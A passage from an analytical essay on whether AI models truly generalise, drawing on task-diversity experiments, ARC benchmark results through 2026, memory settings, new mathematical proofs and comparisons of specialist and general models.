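Even the most specialised networks in these experiments can handle new inputs on familiar tasks, so they are closer to tables of tasks than tables of answers. Cagnetta and Christensen object to calling them "memorising" because their specialist network stores the topics rather than the training documents.

Memorising more tasks, or matching them more loosely, doesn't explain success on new tasks either. Raventós and colleagues replaced each price list in their ideal specialist with a cloud of similar lists, sized to work best on new lists. The transformer still did better once the number of training lists passed a moderate level. In *Scaling to Adapt*, the network also beat a program that searched the same examples for the most similar case, at least when the new worlds differed from the training worlds only in their numerical settings.

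A learned prior is a better explanation, but it can't just match how often each task appeared in training, because it would then give a new price list no weight. The networks behave as if they had a much wider prior. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the extra width comes from an inductive bias towards simple rules. Once there are too many tasks to store compactly, the simplest rule that fits them may also fit tasks that never occurred.

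This would explain why adding more tasks helps in some experiments but not in others. A large number of tasks makes it hard for the network to store a separate solution for each, but it may still learn a rule that works only for the training families. For example, "decide whether this is a line or a wave, then fit it" works for a billion training functions but fails on the sum of a line and a wave. A wider range of tasks helps by ruling out rules that work only in a narrow region. The tasks must also share some structure, or there will be no simple rule to learn.

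The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from experiments with price lists, coloured balls and artificial documents, where researchers can vary one kind of breadth at a time. Adding a game to an agent's training changes the number of tasks, their variety and their shared structure at once, so the experiments with agents can't yet show which of these caused the change in results.

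## Are today's most broadly trained AI models general?

Language models have had much broader experience than the small networks trained on price lists or scrambled digits. After pretraining, many also practise solving problems, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The models now do well at a very wide range of tasks. This may be because they have learned methods that work on new kinds of problem, or because their training has covered so many kinds that testers rarely find a new one. To find out which explanation is right, testers look for tasks that the training is unlikely to have covered.

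### Three versions of ARC

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles for this purpose. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, keeps the puzzles it uses for scoring private. The first version of ARC, from 2019, consists of the coloured grids. The second, from March 2025, has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The third, from March 2026, consists of the small games without instructions.

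The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the first version's private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most approaches scored below 20% until 2024. In that year's competition, *test-time training*, which adjusts a network's parameters on a puzzle's few examples before it answers, reached 53.5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. The Foundation reports that models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026, so training on more text was not enough.

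The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the second version (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

Scores on the third version rose even faster. The March score below comes from the Foundation, and the July score comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal.

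| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

These percentages measure how efficiently a model completes levels, not how many games it wins. If a model finishes a level in *a* actions and a typical successful human needs *h*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above 1. Taking twice as many actions as the human gives 25%, and taking ten times as many gives 1%. Later levels count more, so a model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, with twice the human number of actions, would score about 1.7%. The models of March 2026 scored lower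 than that.

The human standard of 100% is also a little misleading. The Foundation had ten people try each game and kept the game if at least two of them finished it, so one person playing all the games might score well below 100%. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Running it on 55 games cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, which a measure based on actions does not include.

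### How much of the improvement was practice?

Keeping the puzzles private prevents a developer from storing the answers, but it doesn't prevent practice on similar puzzles. The Foundation describes how a model could invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, its training might cover the possible puzzles so densely that it hardly needs to adapt to a new one.

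Some evidence suggests that at least one model's training data included ARC data. ARC's files represent colours as numbers. When the testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, its reasoning treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC's files do. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data were well represented in its training, but they can't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

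Some much smaller systems can solve ARC puzzles with very little practice. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, starts with random parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, looking for the shortest description of that puzzle's examples. With only 76,000 parameters, it solves 20% of the first version's evaluation puzzles. In 2026 a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored about 36% on the second version's public leaderboard. Neither network is a candidate for general intelligence. A good ARC score is therefore evidence of generality only if the system wasn't built for ARC, which is why the Foundation's official leaderboard leaves out specially prepared systems.

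The third version is harder to practise for. Its 25 public games are easier than the 110 private ones and deliberately unlike them, but a developer could still generate thousands of artificial games for training. The best evidence that models learn during a game comes from how they play. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand, which it used to keep track of the game and plan moves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that works similarly. Its agents test guesses about the rules with a few actions, then record in files which ones held up. The system's parameters don't change in response to the test games, and it scored about 76% on the public leaderboard.

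A specialist could do some of this too. The networks trained on a few price lists also used their examples to identify which list applied. Working out the rules of a new game is more impressive when the game is less like anything in training, and nobody has measured that similarity for these models.

### What a model may remember between moves

The same model can score 30 to 48 points more when it keeps its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard set-up keeps only the notes the model writes, while the other preserves its reasoning and compresses it when it gets too long. OpenAI noticed the effect in July 2026, when two settings of this kind tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

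The higher scores are a fairer comparison with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The extra memory contains no advice about the games, but other aids do. Researchers at Duke University wrote software to guide Claude Opus 4.6 through some public games, and its score on a variant of one of them rose from 0% to 97%. Its score stayed at 0% on a game they hadn't prepared for, which suggests that most of the skill in the first case came from the researchers.

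Zeng and colleagues built software that gives a model a method instead of advice. The model must write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this help, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games. So the models of mid-2026 could carry out these steps but seldom organised them without help. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra built its own models of the games.

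### Ability without exposure

Another way to separate ability from exposure is to ask a model to invent something that people have invented since its training ended. Epoch AI did this in Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, using a training technique in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. AI agents had to find a technique that improved a model as much as this one did, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that had already been exposed to the technique did better but still didn't match its full gain.

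This fits the view that models depend on what they have already encountered. But the newer models were also more capable in general, so we can't tell from the study how much of their advantage came from knowing the technique. They still didn't match it, which suggests that knowing about an idea isn't enough to make it work. The test is also hard by human standards, because most researchers, given one attempt, wouldn't invent a technique as good as a recently published one.

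Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, provided evidence for the opposite view when it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%.

Removing the most relevant experience doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Yet the model kept about five sixths of its improvement over its predecessor (48 of 57.5 points). If it had only memorised attacks, it should have lost far more. It most likely kept so much because hacking draws on knowledge of how software works, which the model could learn from ordinary programming. This is real transfer, but between closely related skills, since someone who can find a bug to fix it already has most of the skill needed to exploit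 it. The filter may also have missed some relevant material.

### New theorems

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic problem with n yes-or-no unknowns and many conditions, each involving up to three of the unknowns. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases. The refutation gives a method that, for large enough n, needs fewer than 2^(n/100) steps, fewer than 2^(n/1,000), and so on for any fraction of n.

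Stored answers can't explain this, because nobody had the answer. The training text would even have favoured the wrong answer, since many papers assumed the hypothesis. The proof may combine known techniques, but so do most human proofs, and Chollet himself counts recombining abstractions as one of the two halves of intelligence.

Mathematics could still be a special case. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty, so a model can practise on an unlimited supply of problems and always find out whether it was right. It can also make a huge number of attempts at one problem and keep the one that passes. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026). Chollet and colleagues generalise from such cases, arguing that current methods can reliably automate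 a field if the model's training covers enough of its knowledge and its results can be checked.

However, a checker doesn't make a problem easy. The lock with 60 binary digits has a perfect checker, but trying combinations would still take billions of years. There are far more possible long proofs than combinations of that lock, so a model that finds a long proof must be good at guessing which ideas are worth trying. This ability is a strong inductive bias for mathematics, and the model acquired it from experience.

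For GPT-5.6 Sol, success in mathematics was a poor guide to other abilities. The model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, and at about the same time scored under 8% on games that members of the public could finish. Poor memory settings explain part of that score, but tripling it would still leave the model far behind people. Anyone would expect a person with that record in mathematics to pick up a simple puzzle game. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict this mismatch in a "strange" intelligence.

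Checkability also doesn't explain all the differences between fields. The resources each check requires may matter as much as whether a check exists. The agents in Epoch AI's study could measure exactly how much a new technique helped, but each measurement required a resource-intensive experiment. A proof attempt takes few resources, so a model can try and fail thousands of times.

Research is harder still when there is no agreed way to check the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents worked on questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

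### Specialists and generalists

Several models trained for one field quickly lost their lead in it to general models, although Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists always to beat generalists. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, which has 50 billion parameters, on data that was about half financial text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that it scored 43% on a test of questions about company reports, while the general model GPT-4 scored 76%. In medicine, Google gave one of its general models extra medical training to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on questions like those in the US licensing exam. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 90.2% when the researchers changed only how they asked the questions.

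OpenAI made a similar comparison between two of its own models in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It prepared a version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with extra training in programming and a hand-written strategy for choosing which solutions to submit. This version scored 213 points. The later o3, which had no such strategy, scored 396 under the same limit on submissions, enough for a gold medal.

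In each case the generalist was newer and probably bigger. The results therefore show that extra resources can outweigh specialisation, not that a generalist beats a specialist with equal resources. They also suggest that these fields use many of the same skills as other fields. For example, answering a question about a company's accounts takes arithmetic and careful reading, which a model can learn from many kinds of text.

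Specialists are often still cheaper to run. In late 2025 the winning entry on the second version of ARC, a network of 4 billion parameters, scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, or about $0.80 per correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a puzzle, or about $2.60 per correct answer. The company Poetiq raised that score to 54% with software that had the model repeatedly revise its answers, which cost about $31 a puzzle, or about $57 per correct answer.

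Specialists have a more lasting lead where the output isn't much like text. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts 227 quantities at more than a million points around the globe, in steps of six hours. It produces a ten-day forecast, which contains over nine billion numbers, in less than a minute. A language model writing a thousand numbers a second would need more than three months, and training it on more subjects wouldn't shorten that time.

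A general model can, however, run GraphCast or write the code to train GraphCast's successor, just as a person who is bad at long division can use a calculator. Whether that counts as the model's own ability is the same question as the one about the notebook. Using specialists as tools also makes the choice between specialists and generalists less stark, since the generalist needs only to choose the right specialist and use its answer correctly.

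### Has general intelligence already arrived?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argue that current language models have general intelligence. They take this to mean enough breadth and depth of ability, judged as we judge it in people. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. We don't demand perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human would qualify. They think we also shouldn't demand that a machine work or learn as humans do.

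The argument by Chen and his co-authors is persuasive against anyone who holds people and machines to different standards. It is weaker where it relies on treating both alike because, as with chess, success in an exam can be better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine, which may have memorised much of what people have written on the subject. Success in proving new theorems and on the third version of ARC supports their case, because memory does not easily explain either.

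Models do less well on ordinary work. Epoch AI tested them on jobs its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes a later test that included their successors, in which none of the six models met the standard for an employee. But most people wouldn't meet that standard without training either, so these results are stronger evidence against the claim that models can replace skilled staff than against the claim that they have human-level breadth.

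The more serious objection is that the employee would also improve with experience. This is closer to the ARC Prize Foundation's definition of general intelligence, the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can. Until recently, models gained little from playing the same board game ten times in a row. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially. Ten games is a short time compared with a first year in a job, but the result removes one of the clearer differences between models and people.

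Chollet remains unconvinced that general intelligence is here. In January 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that AI reasoning is tied to what a model knows, while human reasoning isn't, and that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and major innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". The contrast with humans seems too strong, since William Wills could reason well but still starved beside a plant he didn't know how to prepare. Eight months after Chollet's statement, GPT-6 Astra was adapting to new games in fewer actions than most people need.

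According to Faisal, the Foundation's organisers now accept that the best models can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and they cite the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They are building a fourth version of ARC, due in early 2027, to test whether models can produce genuinely new ideas.

Chollet said in December 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This criterion is demanding, because one kind of task is enough to fail it, but it is getting harder to show that models fail. Models took about five years to beat the first version of ARC and less than two to beat the second. They beat the third in just over five months, if we count the score achieved when the model could keep its reasoning. If the fourth version asks for ideas that regular people can't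 produce either, a model's failure on it won't show that the model is less general than they are.
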